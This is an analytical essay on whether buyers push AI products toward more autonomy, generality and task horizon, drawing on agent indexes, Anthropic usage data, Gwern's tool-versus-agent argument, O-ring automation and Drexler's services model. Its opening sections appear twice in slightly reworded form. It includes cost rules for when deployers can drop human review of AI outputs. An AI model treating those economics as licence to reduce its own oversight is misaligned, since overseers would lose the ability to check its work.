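# Market demand for narrow autonomous agents and general-purpose assistants

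## What do autonomy, generality and horizon mean in a product that is sold?

Companies that buy artificial intelligence (AI) for their work mostly choose among three kinds of product. A general assistant, such as ChatGPT in its ordinary chat mode, helps with many kinds of work but leaves most actions to the user. A narrow agent, also called a vertical agent in the industry, takes actions in one kind of work, such as answering a shop's customers and issuing their refunds. A general agent takes actions across many kinds of work. The deployer is the company that uses any of these products and is accountable for it to customers or clients.

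Buyers and sellers use the names "agent" and "assistant" loosely. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) found no standard meaning for "agent" even among the leading developers. OpenAI defines agents by what the customer no longer has to do, calling them "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". Anthropic defines them by how the software runs, with a language model directing its own process and tool use. It is safer to describe a product by its autonomy, generality and horizon than by its name.

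Autonomy is how far a system acts without a person approving or correcting its steps. Generality is how many kinds of work a system can do; for a product, it is how many kinds the seller offers and the deployer permits. Horizon is the length of the tasks a system completes, measured in steps or in the time a skilled person would need. Sellers can raise all three, and people who study AI disagree about whether demand from buyers raises them together or one at a time.

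### High on one, low on another

In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) scored four systems on scales from 0 to 5. A Waymo driverless car got 4 for autonomy and 2 for generality, while ChatGPT-3.5, the 2022 chatbot, got 2 for autonomy and 3 for generality. They also scored "goal complexity", which is close to horizon because one of their proxies for it is the length of the plan a task needs. The car got 4 on that scale and the chatbot got 3. These scores are judgments and the chatbot is long out of date, but the contrast doesn't depend on the exact scores, because the car can cross a city without a driver but cannot draft an email.

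Autonomy is also a design choice. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) imagine five versions of an agent with the same model, tools and abilities, changing only the user's role. In each version, the user wants to understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. As an operator, the user plans the research while the agent suggests search queries and completes bits of code. As a collaborator, the user edits the agent's plan and shares the work. A consultant comments on the plan and findings but cannot take over. An approver steps in only for consequential decisions, and an observer watches but can do little except stop the agent in an emergency. Feng and colleagues also describe a highly autonomous agent with almost no abilities, which can only call a calculator but runs all day in the background without supervision.

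Horizon and autonomy are easier to confuse, since a long task sounds like a task done alone. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, raised this problem with its own measurements. A three-year horizon could mean that an AI can replace a person who gets the usual feedback from a manager on a three-year project, or that it can do that person's job with no feedback at all. With the same horizon, a system might complete a very long task with someone checking every stage, or it might work with far more autonomy and complete the task as a chain, meaning a run of consecutive steps done by AI with a human check only at the end.

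The table shows where four common products usually fall.

| Product | Autonomy | Generality of the product | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat assistant | Low to middling: it replies and waits | Wide | Minutes in chat, longer in research modes |
| Customer support agent | High within set limits: no employee approves each reply | Narrow: one company's customers | Minutes: one conversation |
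| Contract-review agent | Low: it marks clauses and a lawyer decides | Narrow: one kind of document | Perhaps a few hours of a lawyer's reading |
| Coding agent | A setting: from approval of every action to unattended runs | Narrow in the advertising, wider in practice | Hours to days of a programmer's work |

The chat and support rows draw on *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), which documented 30 widely used agent products and placed them on the scale of user roles, from L1 (the user directs) to L5 (the user observes). It placed chat-first assistants at L1 to L3. Agents that businesses had configured on enterprise platforms often ran at L3 to L5 once deployed, triggered by an event such as a new email and working without human involvement. The contract-review row describes a cautious arrangement in which a lawyer signs off on everything, but some products allow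 more autonomy.

One row can cover a wide range of autonomy. Staufer and colleagues put ordinary chat at L1 and the "deep research" mode of the same kind of product at L3 to L5. Coding agents vary even more. Osmani's *Agentic Autonomy Levels* lists features that let Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex work in the background or on a schedule, but a developer can also approve each edit. Anthropic's October 2026 release notes for Claude Science, a product for scientists, describe an "auto mode" that lets the software run code without asking about every step. It is on by default, and the user can turn it off in the settings.

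### Three places where generality can sit

Nearly every one of these products is built on a base model, a trained AI model that is often shared by many products. The base model behind a shop's support agent can usually also summarise a lease or write a wedding speech. The shop's customers never see those abilities because the product adds instructions, a store of company documents and connections to a few systems, such as the order database. The deployer then narrows the agent further through permissions, for example by letting it look up any order and refund small sums but leaving larger refunds to staff.

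The model, the product and the permissions can each be general to a different degree. One example is HubSpot's Breeze, a platform that Staufer and colleagues examined. Its models come only from OpenAI, and HubSpot supplies templates and connections to business data. The customer fills in the templates, chooses which events start an agent and decides whether its actions need approval, which they do by default.

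Large deployers decide how much autonomy to allow an agent separately from judging what it can do. In *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026), Zheng, Dong and colleagues at ExxonMobil give every agent two ratings, one for what it is technically able to do and one for how much autonomy the company will allow it. The first rating only sets an upper limit on the second. They rated one of the company's data engineering agents highly for capability but allowed it a lower level of autonomy. They expect most real applications to stay on the lowest three of their five levels, where a person does the task, decides with the agent's advice, or supervises the work.

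Permissions determine which actions an agent can take as well as who must approve them. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) separates the two and treats reversibility as a property of the action itself. An email to a customer can't be unsent, even if a manager approved it. A deployer worried about mistakes can therefore add an approval step or remove the irreversible action from the agent's options, which requires no staff time per task.

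The claim that "the market wants narrow AI" can be true of products but false of models. Staufer and colleagues found that almost all of the 30 products they studied ran on models from the GPT, Claude or Gemini families, which are all very general. Their sample is imperfect evidence here because it excluded products that could do only one kind of work, such as pure legal-analysis tools. But 13 of the 30 were enterprise platforms, which businesses use to build agents for work such as sales or support. A business that deploys one of these narrow agents also pays for a general model through its supplier. The number of narrow products is therefore a poor measure of demand for narrow models, and a boom in narrow products could benefit the makers of general models.

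Narrowness that comes from limited permissions is also the easiest kind to undo. Giving a support agent access to the billing system may take an afternoon, while making a narrow model general takes training. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel note that the same model can have a hugely different profile depending on its tools and setting, and conclude that the profile needs regular reassessment.

### Putting numbers on them

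The usual measure of autonomy is how many minutes an agent works, or how many steps it takes, before a person intervenes. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), a study of deployed agents, counts steps. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) measures minutes, using records from Claude Code. The median turn, from when the agent starts work to when it stops, lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

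Anthropic itself says those figures need careful reading. A turn also ends when the work is finished, so a faster model produces shorter turns with no loss of autonomy. New users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions behind them did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more, in around 9% of turns against 5% for newcomers. Autonomy therefore rises with experience if measured by approvals and falls if measured by interruptions. Anthropic's explanation is that people stop approving each step and start watching for trouble, which seems to me an accurate description of supervising anyone competent.

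## What do autonomy, generality and horizon mean in a product that is sold?

Companies that buy artificial intelligence (AI) for their work mostly choose among three kinds of product. A general assistant, such as ChatGPT in its ordinary chat mode, helps with many kinds of work but leaves most actions to the user. A narrow agent, which the industry calls a vertical agent, takes actions in one kind of work, such as answering a shop's customers and issuing their refunds. A general agent takes actions across many kinds of work. The deployer is the company that uses any of these products and is responsible for it to customers or clients.

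Buyers and sellers use the names "agent" and "assistant" loosely. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, found no standard meaning for "agent", even among the leading developers. OpenAI defines agents by what the customer no longer has to do, calling them "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". Anthropic defines them by how the software runs, with a language model directing its own process and tool use. It is safer to describe a product by three quantities: autonomy, generality and horizon.

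Autonomy is how far a system acts without a person approving or correcting its steps. Generality is how many different kinds of work a system can do; for a product, it is how many kinds the seller offers and the deployer permits. Horizon is the length of task a system completes, measured in steps or in the time a skilled person would need for it. Sellers can raise all three, but it is an open question whether buyers' spending leads them to do so together or one at a time.

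### High on one, low on another

In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) scored four systems on scales from 0 to 5. A Waymo driverless car got 4 for autonomy and 2 for generality, while ChatGPT-3.5, the 2022 chatbot, got 2 for autonomy and 3 for generality. They also scored "goal complexity", which is close to horizon because one of their proxies for it is the length of the plan a task needs. The car got 4 and the chatbot 3. These scores are judgments and the chatbot is long out of date, but the contrast doesn't depend on the exact scores, since the car can cross a city without a driver but cannot draft an email.

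Designers can also choose how much autonomy an agent has. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) describes five versions of an agent with the same model, tools and request, which is to help the user understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. Only the user's role changes. As an operator, the user plans the research while the agent suggests search queries and completes bits of code. A collaborator edits the agent's plan and splits the work with it. A consultant comments on the plan and findings but cannot take over. An approver steps in only for consequential decisions, and an observer watches and can do little except stop the agent in an emergency. The paper also describes a highly autonomous agent with almost no abilities, which runs in the background without supervision but can only call a calculator.

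Horizon and autonomy are easier to confuse, since a long task sounds like a task done alone. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, raised this problem about its own measurements. If an AI has a horizon of three years, that number alone doesn't show whether it could replace a person on a three-year project who gets the usual feedback from a manager, or do that person's job with no feedback at all. A system might complete a very long task with someone checking every stage, or it might do the task as a chain, meaning a run of consecutive steps that AI does with a human check only at the end. The horizon is the same in both cases, but the system has much more autonomy in the second.

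The table shows where four common products usually fall.

| Product | Autonomy | Generality of the product | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat assistant | Low to middling: it replies and waits | Wide | Minutes in chat, longer in research modes |
| Customer support agent | High within set limits: no employee approves each reply | Narrow: one company's customers | Minutes: one conversation |
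| Contract-review agent | Low: it marks clauses and a lawyer decides | Narrow: one kind of document | Perhaps a few hours of a lawyer's reading |
| Coding agent | A setting: from approval of every action to unattended runs | Narrow in the advertising, wider in practice | Hours to days of a programmer's work |

The chat and support rows draw on *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), which documented 30 prominent agent products and placed them on the scale of user roles, from L1 (the user directs) to L5 (the user observes). It placed chat-first assistants at L1 to L3. Agents that businesses had configured on enterprise platforms often ran at L3 to L5 once deployed, triggered by an event such as a new email, with no person involved while they worked. The contract-review row describes a cautious arrangement in which a lawyer signs off on everything.

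A single product can operate at several levels of autonomy. Staufer and colleagues put ordinary chat at L1 and the "deep research" mode of the same product at L3 to L5. Coding agents vary as much. *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, by Osmani, lists features that let Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex work in the background or on a schedule, but a developer can also sit with Claude Code and approve each action. In some products, autonomy is a setting. Anthropic's October 2026 release notes for Claude Science describe an "auto mode" that lets the software run code without stopping to ask about every step. It is on by default, and the user can turn it off.

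### Three places where generality can sit

Companies build these products on a base model, a trained AI model that many products often share. The base model that powers a shop's support agent can usually also summarise a lease or write a wedding speech. The shop's customers never see these abilities because the product gives the model instructions, company documents and connections to a few systems, such as the order database. The deployer then narrows the agent further through permissions. For example, it may let the agent look up any order and refund small sums but leave larger refunds to staff.

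The model, the product and the permissions can each be general to a different degree. HubSpot's Breeze, one of the platforms that Staufer and colleagues examined, included all three layers in one purchase. Its models came only from OpenAI. HubSpot supplied templates and connections to business data. The customer filled in the templates, chose which events started an agent and decided whether its actions needed approval.

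Some large deployers decide how much autonomy to allow an agent separately from assessing what it can do. In *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026), Zheng, Dong and colleagues at ExxonMobil give every agent one rating for its technical capability and another for how much autonomy the company will allow it. The capability rating only sets an upper limit on the autonomy rating. They rated one of the company's data engineering agents high on capability but set its allowed autonomy at a lower level. They expect most real applications to stay on the lowest three of their five levels, where a person does the task, makes decisions with the agent's advice, or supervises the work.

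An agent's permissions determine which actions it can take and which of those need approval. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) separates the two, and treats reversibility as a property of the action itself. For example, an email to a customer can't be unsent, even if a manager approved it. A deployer worried about mistakes can add an approval step, or it can bar the agent from irreversible actions and leave those to staff.

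The claim that "the market wants narrow AI" can be true of products and false of models. Staufer and colleagues found that almost all of the 30 products they studied ran on very general models from the GPT, Claude or Gemini families. Their sample is imperfect evidence here because it excluded products that could do only one kind of work, such as pure legal-analysis tools. But 13 of the 30 were enterprise platforms, which businesses use to build agents for work such as sales or support. A business that deploys a narrow agent of this kind also pays for a general model through its supplier. A count of narrow products is therefore weak evidence of demand for narrow models, and rapid growth in narrow products could benefit the makers of general models.

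Narrowness in permissions is also the easiest kind to undo, because it doesn't require training, as making a narrow model general does. A company may be able to give a support agent access to the billing system in an afternoon. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel observe that the same model can have a hugely different profile depending on its tools and setting, and they see a case for reassessing each deployment regularly.

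### Putting numbers on them

The usual measure of autonomy is how much an agent does before a person intervenes, in steps or minutes. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), a study of deployed agents, counts steps. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) measures minutes, using records from Claude Code. The median turn, from when the agent starts work to when it stops, lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile turn length grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

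Anthropic calls turn length an imperfect proxy for autonomy. A turn also ends when the agent finishes, so a faster model has shorter turns without being less autonomous. Other measures can conflict, as when autonomy rises with users' experience if measured by approvals but falls if measured by interruptions. New users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users interrupted it in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic's explanation is that people stop approving each step and start watching for trouble.

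Generality has no comparable unit. Counting the tasks that a system performs to a set standard leaves open what counts as one task. Staufer and colleagues judged products by what they could do in practice, regardless of how they were advertised. They classed Claude Code as general-purpose because it can do many other jobs by writing code, and excluded GitHub Copilot as a tool for coding only. For a product on sale, the simplest measure is a list of the kinds of work the deployer allows it to do.

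Horizon is commonly measured in human time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports how long a human expert takes on tasks that an AI has a given chance, typically 50%, of completing. This measures difficulty, and METR warns against reading it as the time an agent spends working. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

Anthropic ran into the same confusion between horizon and running time in early 2026. METR had put the horizon of its model Claude Opus 4.5 at nearly five hours, while even extremely long turns in Claude Code lasted about 42 minutes. Anthropic explained that the two numbers are not comparable. METR's figure is the time a human would need for a test task that the model does with no user present, while the Claude Code figure is elapsed time in real use, where the agent pauses and people interrupt. If an agent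 does a five-hour job in forty minutes and its successor does it in ten, running time has fallen, but the job would still take a human five hours. The five-hour horizon is also out of date. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives about a work week for recent models.

An agent can also be highly autonomous and have a short horizon. Anthropic found agents that monitor email and alert someone to urgent messages, and rated them 7.5 out of 10 for autonomy. Such an agent could run for a month on tasks that would each take a person a minute. Doing more tasks doesn't lengthen the horizon. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, so a support agent that closes ten thousand complaints a week still has the horizon of one complaint.

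### Joint or separate pressure

Joint pressure means that a buyer who pays for more autonomy, generality or horizon also gets more of the other two. Under separate pressure, each has its own price and its own obstacle, so a buyer can get a lot of one and very little of the others.

Both buyers and sellers could create pressure for autonomy, generality and horizon to increase together. Buyers may value one dimension more when another is high, which economists call complementarity. For example, a buyer gains more from handing over a five-hour task if nobody has to supervise it. For sellers, the cheapest way to improve one dimension may also improve another, as it would if training a model on long programming tasks also made it better at legal drafting. These pressures may differ between pairs of dimensions, so autonomy and horizon could rise together for years while the product stays in one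 line of work.

The evidence is mixed on whether autonomy and horizon come under joint pressure. According to a talk summary from AI Engineer (2026), a conference for people who build with these models, early coding agents working alone would hit an error and soon return to the user, so delegation saved little supervision. Longer horizons made the unattended product more useful, which looks like joint pressure on both. But Anthropic found that the longest turns in Claude Code lengthened smoothly, without a jump at each new model, and inferred that users were granting less autonomy than the models could already handle. Anthropic sells the product and has an interest in that reading. If that reading is right, autonomy faces a separate obstacle that better models alone don't remove.

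Several forces affect the answer. Labor savings are the wages a deployer no longer pays when AI does the work. Verification cost is the human time and money needed to establish that AI work is right. Liability is the legal responsibility for harm the system causes. A supplier's pricing can strengthen or weaken these forces. Under outcome pricing, the supplier charges for each finished result, such as a resolved complaint, instead of for each user or unit of computing, so it may earn nothing for a draft that an employee has to finish.

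Arguments about AI safety depend, often implicitly, on whether the market pushes for autonomy, generality and long horizons jointly or separately. One argument that advanced AI threatens humanity includes the claim that companies will build systems that pursue goals because such systems outsell mere tools. AI Impacts' *How large are economic incentives for agentic AI over tool AI?* presents this claim as a step in the argument and concludes that such systems will probably often be more commercially desirable. If the pressure is joint, a rule that keeps AI supervised, narrow or limited to short tasks must also withstand demand for the other two dimensions. If it is separate, a society could give up one dimension with only a modest economic loss. Even if products were limited, very general models would still exist, because narrow products run on them.

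## When does it pay to remove the person from the task?

The most direct reason for deployers to make AI more autonomous is to save on labor. A company that uses AI to draft, sort or recommend still pays someone to read the output and act on it, and it saves those wages only if it lets the system act alone. People began debating how strong this incentive is before companies sold today's AI agents, when they disagreed about whether powerful AI should only give advice.

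### Tool AI and the economic reply

The best-known case for advice-only AI is made in *Thoughts on the singularity institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012). Holden Karnofsky was then co-executive director of GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and was writing about the Singularity Institute, a charity that worked on the dangers of superintelligent AI. His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one, and the user decides whether to drive it or ask for another. Any such program calculates which action would best serve a goal. A tool then reports the answer, while an agent carries out the action. Karnofsky thought programmers could separate the calculation from the action in nearly all software, so even a very general AI could run as a tool and be "extraordinarily useful but far more safe".

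In emails a year earlier, Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) had discussed whether such a tool would stay a tool. Karnofsky wrote that hooking Maps up to drive the car was "neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person". Jaan Tallinn, a programmer, thought the arrangement was unstable because someone only had to connect a trivial "master" program that repeatedly queried the tool for the best action and then performed it. Driverless taxis now carry paying passengers. They took many years of engineering, so Karnofsky was right about the difficulty, but he was wrong that no reasonable person would be tempted.

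*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), by the independent researcher Gwern, gives the fullest economic answer. It relies on Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that a process can't take less time than a step that can't be sped up, so speeding up the other steps helps less and less. Once the AI is fast, the person is the slow step. In Gwern's example of high-frequency trading, if a human overseer accounts for half the delay in each decision, improving the algorithm can at most double the speed.

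People can also introduce errors. In "advanced chess", where humans play with a computer's help, players at first chose most of the moves themselves and used the computer to catch blunders. Later they mostly picked among moves the computer suggested. According to Gwern, from about 2007 players increasingly won because the opposing human made a mistake, even one as simple as a slip of the mouse.

Gwern also argues that buyers want results and accept advice only as a substitute. A driver wants to arrive without driving, and an investor wants the profit more than the stock tip. This is often true, but it assumes that buyers can say in advance what result they want. Karnofsky liked Google Maps partly because a user who dislikes a route can change the settings and look again. People choosing a house or a litigation strategy may work out what they want by comparing the options, so making that comparison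 themselves is part of what they are paying for.

### What the remaining minutes are worth

Suppose a task takes a person 60 minutes and AI can do 45 minutes of that work, leaving 15 minutes for the person to read and approve the result. If the AI does its part ten times as fast as the person did, the task takes 19.5 minutes, about a third of the original time. If it is a hundred times as fast, the task takes 15.45 minutes. Even if the AI were instant, the person would still need 15 minutes, so the task can get at most four times faster. Removing the person would cut the time with the hundred-times-faster AI from 15.45 minutes to 27 seconds.

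Gwern concludes that the incentive to remove the person grows as AI improves. In this example, the incentive from speed grows but the incentive from wages does not. The approval costs 15 minutes of pay whether the AI takes four minutes or one second, so a deployer that cares only about payroll saves the same amount by dropping it before or after an upgrade. A trading firm that makes money by being first gains far more after the upgrade. Speed also matters to a customer waiting for a refund, but getting a contract back in 27 seconds is of little use if the signing is next week.

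Real review times are close to the ones in this example. *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's test of AI on realistic professional tasks, estimated the savings for an expert who asks a model for a draft, reviews it, and does the task by hand if no draft is good enough. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) reworked the figures for GPT-5. The expert takes 404 minutes to do a task by hand and 109 to review a draft, which the model produces in about 4.5. Graders preferred the draft to the expert's own work 39% of the time. If the expert tries the model once and redoes every failure from scratch, the average task still takes about 360 minutes, a speedup of only 1.12 times. Repeated tries raise the speedup to 1.39 times. If every draft passed, it would be 3.56 times, and instant drafts would raise it only to about 3.7.

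GPT-5 came out in 2025, and newer models fail less often. If 90% of drafts passed, the same calculation would give a speedup of about 2.6, and nearly three quarters of the remaining human time would be review. Better models therefore bring deployers closer to the ceiling, where most of the remaining savings would come from the reviewer's wages. In software engineering, *Human Oversight and Overload* (2026) cites practitioners who found that oversight sometimes took more effort than the AI saved. Users in that position can check less or stop using the AI for that work.

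### The cost of being wrong

None of this counts the errors that the reviewer catches. Gwern offers a short proof that an agent is never worse than a tool. An agent can limit itself to giving advice, as a tool does, so it at least matches the tool, and it does better where acting helps. Gwern adds that the agent needs enough data to learn when to stop acting.

The proof holds for an agent that always chooses its best option. The agents that deployers buy sometimes choose wrongly, and the option to hold back doesn't help when the agent is confident but wrong. The proof also compares an agent with a tool, while a deployer compares an agent with a tool plus a reviewer, who may have information that the software lacks. An agent could match that pair by asking the reviewer whenever it was unsure, but then the deployer would be paying the reviewer again.

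A deployer can estimate whether a check is worth its cost. Suppose a check costs $5 and would catch the 2% of outputs that are wrong. Checking 100 outputs costs $500 and catches two errors, so the deployer pays $250 for each error it avoids. Dropping the check pays only when an error costs less than $250. As a general rule, dropping a check pays when

error rate × loss per error < cost of the check

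where the error rate counts only mistakes that the check would catch. The rule gives very different answers for a shop's refunds and a company's contracts. The figures here are illustrative.

| Output | Error rate | Loss per error | Expected loss | Cost of check | Drop the check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approving a $40 refund | 2% | $40 | $0.80 | $5 | Yes |
| Refusing a $40 refund, when a wrong refusal loses a customer worth $300 | 2% | $300 | $6 | $5 | No |
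| Accepting a contract clause that could cost $100,000 | 2% | $100,000 | $2,000 | $200 | No |

The shop could therefore let an agent approve small refunds alone but send refusals to staff. If a wrong approval loses the whole refund, the agent could approve anything under $250, which is one reason large refunds commonly go to a person. The contract check is worthwhile until the error rate falls below 0.2%, or one clause in 500. These calculations assume that the deployer bears the loss, which depends on the law and its contracts.

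Part of Gwern's argument still holds if an agent can identify its doubtful outputs. Suppose it flags 10% of refund approvals, and these contain three quarters of its errors. The flagged approvals are then wrong 15% of the time, so even a $40 refund has an expected loss of $6, which justifies a $5 check. The others are wrong about 0.56% of the time, and the agent could approve those without a check up to $900. The deployer pays for a tenth of the checks and still catches most of the errors. The amount of autonomy that is profitable therefore depends on both how often the agent is right and how well it identifies its doubtful cases.

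As *Counting the Bandages* points out, *GDPval* assumes that reviewers catch every error, but they miss some. If a reviewer catches only half of the errors in the $5 example, each avoided error costs $500, so careless review strengthens the case for skipping review. Review is worth even less when the reviewer spoils good outputs, as the chess players who misclicked did.

The rule also uses average losses, which suits small, independent errors. But an agent that misreads a new returns policy could approve 10,000 bad refunds overnight and cost the shop $400,000. Gwern mentions Knight Capital, a trading firm that suffered a disaster of this kind, and explains that staff may struggle to find a fault in fast software before the losses mount. Gwern also lists fear of rare disasters and of many systems failing together among the things that may slow or stop the adoption of agents. A deployer can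 limit this risk by capping total refunds per hour. It can also keep checking one output in fifty, which costs ten cents per output and shows whether the error rate has changed.

Karnofsky had already suggested that a tool could gain autonomy in one area, collecting data, with its users skipping particular steps of human review once those steps had proved reliable. A business can apply the same reasoning to refunds, then to exchanges, then to warranty claims. As models improve, more checks become worth dropping under the rule. At an error rate of 0.5%, the break-even loss in the $5 example rises from $250 to $1,000. In the discussion under *Tools want to become agents*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one reader asked how anyone would stop people from making a tool more of an agent when each little step seemed a good idea at the time. Many of those steps would be good ideas for a deployer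 that bears its own losses.

### Does saving labor reward breadth?

Companies mostly hire people for jobs, and a job is a bundle of tasks. If AI takes over 19 of the 20 tasks of a company's only payroll clerk, the company still employs a clerk. *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* gives the example of a firm that must spend $10 million to automate one task. The firm has much more reason to spend it if that task is the last one in a job still done by a person, because it then saves the wages. Saving wages is therefore a reason to want an agent that can do the whole job, but not one that can do more. An agent that does all the clerk's work is worth no more to the payroll department if it can also design a logo.

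An autonomous AI can save labor costs with very little generality when a job consists mostly of one task. Long-haul truck drivers spend most of their working time driving, and others usually do the loading and logistics, so a truck that can only drive itself could do most of the job. A management consultant has at least seven or eight distinct tasks, including research, data analysis, presentations and reassuring the client, so an AI would have to be far more general to save the consultant's salary.

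Gans and Goldfarb (2026) show in *O-Ring Automation* that automating part of a job can also make the remaining person more valuable. Their model builds on the economist Michael Kremer's 1993 theory, named after the faulty seal that destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In the model, the quality of a job's output is the product of the qualities of its tasks, so doing one task badly reduces the value of doing the others well. A worker divides a fixed amount of time among the tasks, and spending more time on a task improves its quality. A machine does a task at a fixed quality for a fixed rent.

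In a simple example, a worker has four hours for a job with four tasks, and the quality of a task done by hand equals the hours spent on it. Output is the product of the four qualities, so spending one hour on each task gives 1 × 1 × 1 × 1 = 1. The firm can automate tasks with machines of quality 0.8, which is lower than the worker achieves in an hour. Excluding the machines' rent, output changes as follows.

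| Tasks automated | Worker's hours on each remaining task | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.33 | 1.90 |
| 2 | 2 | 2.56 |
| 3 | 4 | 2.05 |
| 4 | No worker | 0.41 |

Output rises at first, even though the machines do poorer work, because the worker has more time for the remaining tasks. Gans and Goldfarb call this the focus mechanism. The third machine lowers output, so the firm would install it only as a step toward removing the worker and saving the wage. Gans and Goldfarb therefore expect firms to adopt some kinds of automation in bundles, even when the machines improve smoothly. The last task is also the hardest to hand over without losing quality. The worker now spends four hours on it instead of one, which sets a much higher standard for a machine to match.

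The person is the bottleneck in both Amdahl's law and the O-ring model, but the two models lead to different responses. The deployer should remove the person's step if it only adds delay, but keep it and automate everything else if the person's extra time improves the result. A lawyer who no longer reads routine documents may give clients better strategic advice, while someone who clicks "approve" on refunds all day probably adds little by spending longer on each one.

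Job boundaries are less fixed than the payroll clerk example suggests. A company with a hundred clerks can cut staff without automating every task if the work doesn't grow. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans argues that if AI does 90% of a lawyer's job, the remaining work may expand to fill the day, or there may be fewer lawyers. Firms can also redraw the jobs. When AI begins to read scans, a hospital might give radiologists a broader role that combines consulting with doctors and overseeing the model, or it might split those tasks between two specialists. Gans (2026) formally models such choices in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* and finds that automation can eliminate a less expert role while preserving the top job. A company that can gather the routine parts of many jobs into one role can then buy a narrow agent for that role, so an agent needs less breadth to save labor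 than existing job descriptions imply.

Breadth may still increase the pressure for autonomy by making a system's work take longer to check. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), a study of policing, argues that an officer can oversee a narrow tool because it produces one score of known accuracy, which the officer only has to judge in context. A general system does the officer's analysis itself, so a meaningful check takes the time and expertise that the system was supposed to free. The paper concludes that police forces can get the promised savings only to the extent that they relax oversight. The *GDPval* figures suggest that this is too strong as a general rule, since reviewing a professional's task took 27% of the time needed to do it. But that is still a lot of time, and a deployer could eliminate it only by trusting the system without review.

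### Pricing autonomy for a whole economy

*Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), published by the research organization RAND, gives a much larger estimate of what autonomy is worth. It compares two scenarios for 2025 to 2045. In "Tool World", AI helps human workers and researchers but never replaces them. In "Agent World", AI can do any human job, and companies can add AI workers by buying more computing power. Economic output in both scenarios depends on capital, technology and labor. Labor includes only human workers in Tool World, but in Agent World it also includes AI agents, each of which does the work of one to ten people. The agents also do research, which raises productivity across the economy.

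Nobody knows the right values for many of these quantities, so Sytsma ran the model 1,000 times with values drawn from wide ranges.

| World | Mean annual growth | Median annual growth | Average GDP in 2045, with no AI = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.8% | 1.8% | 1.00 |
| Tool World | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1.03 |
| Agent World | 5.8% | 4.6% | 3.68 |

Agent World grew faster than Tool World by a mean of 3.8 percentage points a year and a median of 2.6. The mean is higher because a few runs produced explosive growth. Tool World grew slightly faster in about 2% of runs, when agents were inefficient and computing power was scarce.

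Sytsma calls the general result unsurprising, because the model limits Tool World, but not Agent World, to the growth of the human population. The size of the gap also depends on favorable assumptions about Agent World: that developers have solved alignment, so agents reliably do what people want, and that the economy adjusts without disruption. Agent World also treats AI and human labor as perfect substitutes, whereas the O-ring model assumes nearly the opposite, that each task makes the others more valuable. Sytsma accepts that growth in Agent World would probably be much lower if people and AI were complements.

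Sytsma's model cannot isolate the economic value of autonomy because its two worlds also differ in generality. Tool World has narrow, specialized systems that assist people, while Agent World has general systems that work alone and can multiply. Separating the two effects would require at least two more worlds, one with narrow systems that act alone, such as driverless trucks, and one with general systems that always work under supervision. The current numbers don't show whether supervised general AI would produce most of the extra growth. If it did, a society could require human approval and lose little of that growth.

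Gains to a whole economy also differ from what a buyer will pay. Much of the growth in Agent World comes from research that makes everyone more productive, and a company that deploys an AI researcher captures only part of that benefit. Society must also weigh costs that a single buyer can mostly ignore. Sytsma calculates that safety or other benefits worth 1.2 to 2.8 times current annual GDP would justify choosing Tool World through 2045, and considers this a fairly low bar if the alternative carries a risk of catastrophe. The shop with the $40 refunds would save $5 by dropping the check and lose 80 cents to expected errors, so it would pay at most $4.20 per refund for an agent that works without the check.

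## Does competition favor one general system or many narrow ones?

A shop that would pay up to $4.20 per refund for an agent that works without anyone checking its work has no obvious reason to pay more for one that can also draft contracts. The agent's supplier might still find a general system cheaper to build than a narrow one, depending on what developers spend to train a model, adapt it to a job and run it. The best-known argument for many narrow systems predates today's base models.

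### Services instead of a general agent

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), written for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, Eric Drexler argued that buyers have little practical reason to want artificial general intelligence (AGI) in the form of an agent. He meant a single system that improves itself and tends to pursue its own goals in the world. He instead proposed "comprehensive AI services", a large collection of systems that each do a bounded task, such as translating text, and that together can do anything an AGI agent could.

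His argument starts from what people pay for, which is a service such as driving a car or proving a theorem. They compare services by scope, quality, reliability and cost. No single service needs every ability. Customers will keep asking for new services, and creating them requires a general ability, but this ability is also a set of tasks, from design and testing to upgrades. AI can take over more of these tasks without becoming part of the product. Keeping components separate also lets a company test each one, reuse those that work and have competing systems check each other.

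Drexler argues that buyers gain nothing from having every ability inside one self-modifying system. His collection of services includes one that coordinates the others behind a single interface, so a customer could ask it for anything and never notice the parts. He therefore gives no reason to expect buyers to refuse the general agents now on sale.

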